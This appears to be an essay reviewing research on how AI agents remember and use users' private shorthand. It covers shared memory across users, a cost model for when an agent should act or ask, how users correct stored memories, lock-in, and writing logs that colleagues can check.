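In one set of questions, the asker used different words from the colleague whose messages contained the evidence. For example, a manager might ask about "alignment" when the engineers had written only about "PPO", a training method. The best memory system answered 38% of these questions correctly, and a plain keyword search answered 14%. Even when a system found the right message, it usually got the answer wrong.

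Across all six types of question, the best memory system scored 46%. Keyword search over the original messages scored 43%, better than four of the five agent memory systems. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that an ordinary search-based agent had failed. The comparison still suggests that most of these systems lose useful information when they turn a group's messages into notes.

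Yang and colleagues blame two practices that do little harm when a system has a single user. First, the systems use a person's name to choose where to store a memory, but not to interpret it. Second, when two statements conflict, the systems tend to replace the older one. If Ana says that the short deck has five slides and Ben later says that it has ten, such a system may keep only Ben's version, although each statement is correct for the person who made it.

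The vocabulary in this test depended on people's jobs, so a model could work out some of it from general knowledge. General knowledge wouldn't help with a phrase that only Ana and the agent have agreed on.

The agent also has to choose its words when it addresses Ana and Ben together. If it says "the short deck", Ben won't understand, and if it explains the phrase every time, Ana has to keep reading what she already knows. Si On Yoon and Sarah Brown-Schmidt found that when people addressed two listeners, only one of whom knew the name for a picture, they tended to describe it for the one who didn't, which the researchers call aiming low. With three or four listeners, speakers considered what the group as a whole knew and balanced the needs of those who knew the name with the needs of those who didn't.

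An agent could aim low by writing "the short deck (five slides, without the financial figures)" the first time it uses the phrase in front of Ben. Ana would spend an extra second or two reading it. In a large team where only one person is new, the agent could instead use the short name in the group and explain it to the newcomer in a private message, which a speaker in a room can't easily do.

But explaining a phrase can disclose private information. If Ana cut the figures because sales had collapsed, an agent that explains the short deck might reveal the collapse to the whole group. According to Chen and colleagues, models leaked more private information in conversations with several people than in comparable one-to-one conversations, and each leak reaches everybody present. The agent can't rely on a general list of private topics, because people differ in what they consider private. *Who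 Remembers What?* (2026) bases its privacy test on survey answers in which the same kind of fact was private for one person and not for another.

### What sharing is good for

Giving every user a completely separate memory would close most of these routes, but then Ben would gain nothing from what the agent has learned with Ana and the rest of the team.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called ShareMem, which pools experience of how to do a task but keeps each user's preferences separate. The agent also uses the pooled experience to decide which preferences to look up. For instance, it might learn from working with Ana to check, before making slides, how long they should be and who will present the figures. When it makes slides for Ben, it would check the same things but take the answers only from its stored memory of Ben.

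The researchers tested ShareMem with four models on three sets of tasks. They compared it with agents that had only their own user's experience and preferences:

| Task | Gain from shared experience |
|---|---|
| Steps completed correctly on websites | 2.4 to 4.1 points |
| Success with deliveries, travel and other services | 1.3 to 2.5 points |
| Following a user's rules when writing code | 0.2 to 2.9 points |

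These gains are consistent but small. Users' own preferences mattered far more. On the service tasks, they raised one model's success rate from 7% to 27%, and ShareMem raised it a further two points to 29%. The design of the website test also favoured sharing, because no user had earlier experience with the site being tested. When the researchers redistributed the same experience so that nearly every user had some with that site, one model's average gain fell from 4.1 points to slightly below zero.

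In another version, agents could also see other people's preferences. The software labelled each preference with its owner and reserved seven of ten places for the current user's preferences. Without the reserved places, fewer than two of the ten preferences belonged to the current user. The instructions described other users' preferences as only hints. With every model, this version did worse on average than ShareMem on both the service and coding tasks.

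Hu and colleagues then looked for cases in which an agent failed because it followed another user's preference. Among failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, they counted a case only if a model confirmed it in three separate checks. They found 235 cases among 6,809 failures on the service tasks (3.5%) and 166 among 4,904 on the coding tasks (3.4%). The rate on the coding tasks ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek to 10.7% for Google's Gemma.

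The audit probably missed some misuse because it left out tasks that succeeded and rechecked only cases that the same model had already flagged. Even so, it shows that owner labels don't prevent every mistake. The labels worked better in the password experiment, perhaps because another user's coding style looks more like useful advice than another user's password does.

ShareMem has no obvious place for a convention that belongs to a team. If the sales team's meaning of "the short deck" goes into the pooled experience, Ben in the legal department may get it too. If it counts as a personal preference, every member of the sales team needs a separate copy, and the copies can become inconsistent. A store for each team would solve this if someone kept its member list up to date.

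The agent would then have to decide whose behaviour can change the team's meaning. If Ana adds a sixth slide twice in a row, that is good evidence that she now wants six, but her colleagues may still expect five.

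## When should an agent use, check or drop a convention?

When Ana asks for "the short deck", the agent can follow its record and make five slides, ask whether she still means that, or ignore the record and make an ordinary short presentation. The best choice depends on how likely the record is to be right and how much trouble a mistake would cause her.

### Comparing a mistake with a question

Let $p$ be the probability that the convention still holds, $L$ the time that a mistake would cost Ana, and $c$ the time she needs to read and answer a question. If the agent acts on the convention, the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, the cost is $c$, assuming that her answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

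$$(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose it takes Ana half a minute to answer a question from the agent. Fixing a mistake takes her one minute if she opens the slides and tells the agent to put the figures in, but thirty if the agent has already emailed the slides to the sales team and she has to send a corrected version. (These times are made up.) In the earlier calculation, the agent was 69% sure of her meaning after eight consistent uses, and 45% sure after a further year of silence.

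| | One-minute mistake | Thirty-minute mistake |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.69$ | 0.31 minutes: act | 9.3 minutes: ask |
| $p = 0.45$ | 0.55 minutes: ask | 16.5 minutes: ask |

The agent can act without asking only if $p$ is at least $1 - c/L$, which is 50% for the one-minute mistake and 98.3% for the thirty-minute one. This threshold is one way to quantify when understanding is good enough for current purposes, a standard that Horvitz and Paek (2000) tried to define formally in *Grounding Criterion*.

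If the agent updates its estimate as in the earlier calculation, Ana would have to use the phrase consistently 235 times before the agent reached the 98.3% threshold and stopped asking. A direct answer such as "yes, that's always what I mean" should therefore raise the estimate much more than a single use does.

For a one-minute mistake at $p = 0.45$, asking is less clearly the best choice than it appears in the table, because the agent could also drop the convention. If the phrase has only one other possible meaning and the agent acts on that, it is wrong with probability 0.45. The expected loss is then 0.45 minutes, slightly less than the loss from asking. But "any brief set of slides" could describe many different decks, so asking is still better unless the agent would get an ordinary short deck right about nine times in ten.

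Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a similar choice between three options in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked if it was in between. Users could set both thresholds. For a convention with a single rival meaning, the thresholds are $c/L$ and $1 - c/L$. If a question takes half a minute and a mistake wastes thirty minutes, the agent should ask whenever $p$ is between 1.7% and 98.3%. If a mistake wastes only one minute, both thresholds are 50%, so asking is never better than acting on the likelier meaning.

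People roughly follow this logic. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people imagined being given an instruction, such as to get a pot from a cabinet, and rated how likely they would be to ask a question before acting. Ratings were about 20 points out of 100 higher when there were two possible actions instead of one, but adding a third made no difference. Ratings rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People seem to ask once they have any real doubt, and to adjust less to the stakes than they would if they followed the rule exactly.

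Without help, language models may not judge well whether a question is worth asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort. Their method estimates how much an answer would improve the result before it asks. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked.

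### Between acting and asking

Sometimes the agent can cover both meanings. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people chose how to answer questions such as "What drinks do you have?" If they didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, they tended to list everything when the list was short and to ask when it was long. Ana's agent could make the five slides and put the revenue slide in a separate file. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week.

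The agent can also proceed in a way that makes a mistake easy to see:

- **Spell the term out:** "Here's the short deck: five slides, no financial figures."
- **Hedge:** "I think this is what you call the short deck."
- **State the assumption:** "I've left the figures out because finance presents them. Tell me if that has changed."

A hedge shows that the agent is unsure, but not what it is unsure about. Human speakers mostly stop hedging once their partner accepts a term, so an agent's hedges are informative only if it does the same. Stating the assumption is the most useful option when a convention may be out of date, because it gives Ana the reason for the convention as well as its content. She may have forgotten why the figures were missing, but she will know that her finance colleague has left.

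OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has similar guidance. According to the passage quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), a trivial question may be better "stated as an assumption that the user can correct", while mistakes that are hard to reverse justify more caution. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reached a compatible result with simulated users. When users could easily correct an answer, asking first often had no benefit under their method.

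The agent can often reduce the time a mistake wastes. If it saves the email to the sales team as a draft and states its assumption at the top, a wrong guess takes up about a minute of Ana's time instead of thirty. If it needs to ask, it can work on the other slides while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes this possibility in its model.

The agent's question should also address what it is unsure about. *Vision* (2026) distinguishes questions about what a user generally wants from questions about the present situation. An agent that doubts the convention itself can ask, "Does the short deck still leave out the figures?" and should record the answer. If it only doubts whether the convention applies today, it can ask, "Is this one for the sales team?" The answer to that question shouldn't change what "the short deck" means.

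An agent should drop a convention by setting it aside, not deleting it. A chatbot user in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) asked for a way to block memories temporarily and reactivate them later.

### What the calculation leaves out

A question can disrupt Ana's work by more than half a minute. The tenth one of the day is more annoying than the first, and any question is more disruptive when she is concentrating on something else. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer emails before LookOut offered to help, so he built in a delay. If several agents work for Ana, each may treat its own question as a minor interruption even though they all compete for her attention.

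An answer may also leave the agent unsure, for instance if Ana types "yes, the usual" without reading the question. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule: compare the result expected after the possible answers with the result of acting now, and ask only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When a mistake wastes thirty minutes and $p = 0.69$, a question that removes only half the risk still saves an expected 4.65 minutes. When a mistake wastes one minute and $p = 0.45$, the question would have to remove 91% of the risk to be worth half a minute.

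An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three replies each person received broke one of the stated requirements.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
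|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies they received fitted their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. For example, someone who had said she would install the lock herself might get a reply that respected this but had the lock arriving after two weeks.

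Ana may likewise check the slides less carefully if she has just confirmed that she wants "five slides, as usual". Suppose one deck in ten contains some other mistake, and she loses thirty minutes if she misses it. If a question makes her 13 percentage points more likely to miss it, as in the experiment, asking adds an expected loss of $0.13 \times 0.1 \times 30 = 0.39$ minutes. The total is then 0.89 minutes, so asking is no longer worthwhile in the one-minute case at $p = 0.45$. Asking is still clearly worthwhile when a mistake wastes thirty minutes.

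The one-minute figure applies only if Ana notices the mistake. Even without questions, people in the experiment later said they had noticed the specific fault in only half of the faulty replies. If Ana misses half of the agent's mistakes, and each missed one loses her thirty minutes, the average mistake loses her 15.5 minutes. Acting silently at $p = 0.69$ then loses her 4.8 minutes on average, far more than asking a question would. If the agent states its assumption and she reads it, which takes perhaps three seconds, a mistake again loses her one minute, and the expected total is 0.36 minutes. Nobody has tested whether stated assumptions make people less careful in the way that questions do.

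An agent shouldn't use or share some information, such as a confidential reason for leaving out the figures, even when it is sure the information is correct. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to treat unlabelled private content as confidential by default. A model that is unsure whether information is sensitive should ask for authorisation or avoid the interaction. The agent therefore has to check whether it may use or share the information before it compares any drawbacks.

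### What people think of replies that use memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like what an assistant does with its memories. The researchers had 87 people compare pairs of replies to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. The same model wrote both replies, one with nine of the person's memories and one without. The instructions for using memories varied:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without | About the same |
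|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use them whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory over those without, 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without memory, 60% to 31%. The researchers had selected questions for which memories changed the answer substantially, so the figures don't apply to an average conversation.

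Automatic judges chose replies with memory more often than people did. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the reply with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time. Developers who rely on a judge like this could end up training assistants to use memories too often.

The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict which reply a person will prefer, which developers can use to train an assistant. It predicted 73% of clear preferences correctly, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for always choosing the reply written without memory. That is close to the highest accuracy possible, because people who repeated the task three days later chose the same side in 74% of cases where they had first expressed a strong preference. Headings and length influenced the prediction most, followed by how relevant the memories were and whether they justified the reply's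 assumptions about the user. Training an assistant with this model might therefore produce longer replies with more headings as well as better use of memory.

These were single questions on general topics, and the users hadn't asked the model to draw on their past. But Ana can't use "the short deck" in her own sense unless the agent remembers it, so her use of the phrase gives the agent a reason to use the memory that an unrelated question would not.

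People also differ in how much control they want. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of AI companions wanted the system to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to be able to mark entries as outdated or incorrect. A single threshold wouldn't suit both, which is a good reason to let users set it, as LookOut did.

### Do people correct what an assistant remembers?

Assistants save most memories without the user asking. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had requested only 5% of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, close to the share in the audit by Dash and colleagues. This figure doesn't measure how often people later check, correct or delete a memory.

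Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, watched 15 people try to stop an assistant from keeping something they had told it. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven told the assistant in the chat to forget it, and two deleted the conversation. Several doubted that any of this had worked, and one person tested whether the assistant could still recall the information. The researchers had built the app and nobody had used it before, so people might do better with a product they use regularly.

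Some people don't look for a memory page because they don't know the assistant remembers anything between conversations. Several of the 18 people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* thought memory lasted only one conversation. If Ana thinks so too, she may start a new chat to get rid of one of the assistant's unwanted habits and not understand why it comes back.

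An agent shouldn't assume that a user has approved a note just because they haven't corrected it. It should accept corrections in the chat, where people are most likely to make them, and show what it has changed. If Ana writes "no, with the figures", the agent could reply that it has added the figures to this deck and ask whether to include them every time.

Xu and colleagues also tested standing rules that let users choose in advance what kinds of information to keep out of memory. Twelve of 15 participants found the assistant's memory easier to understand with these rules. But the rules exclude whole conversations, and one participant pointed out that a long conversation may contain months of unrelated material. If Ana had a rule excluding health information and mentioned her health while explaining "the short deck", the agent could lose the definition too.

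### Does private shorthand tie a user to one agent?

A new agent won't have any of the conventions Ana has built with her current one. After a few years, she might stay with a product she no longer likes because starting again seems like too much work. She may also rely on the agent's record of what they agreed. She knows that "the short deck" gives her the right slides, but may no longer remember exactly what she agreed to leave out.

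The phrases themselves can be replaced fairly quickly. If Ana has 40 and each takes half a minute to explain, she needs 20 minutes. She can also take records with her. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used their rights under European data protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT conversations, and those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ChatGPT write an editable profile of them. However, that profile covered personal details, preferences on ten topics and recent questions, so it could easily have left out an agreed phrase.

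Lock-in is harder to avoid when nobody has written a convention down. An agent that stores what it learns in model weights can't give Ana a definition to take to another agent, and a new agent with a full copy of her conversations would still have to work out what she meant. A list of terms in plain words, in a file that Ana owns, would solve most of the problem. The agent could write the list and keep it up to date, which would spare her most of the work. She would still have to teach a new agent any habits that neither she nor the old agent had noticed.

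### Can colleagues follow and check the work?

Suppose Ana is ill and Ben takes over. The agent's log reads "Made the short deck as usual and sent it." Ben can't tell from this that the revenue figures are missing, or whether someone left them out on purpose. A manager reviewing the agent's work couldn't tell either, and might approve a mistake because it looks like an office custom.

People who work closely together cause this problem too, but an agent can avoid it more easily. It can understand Ana's shorthand without using it in anything other people will read. Writing a longer description takes a person time and effort, but an agent can add a sentence with almost none. The log could read, "Made five slides for the sales team from the quarterly presentation. Left out the financial figures because finance presents them separately." Ben could then check the slides against the description,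 and would know to ask whether finance still presents the figures.

A full description can still be wrong if the agent has misunderstood Ana, and Ben may find it more convincing than a vague one. A link to the conversation in which she set the terms would let him check, if he has permission to read it. If she has kept her reason private, the agent can note in the log that she told it to leave out the figures, and Ben can ask her why.
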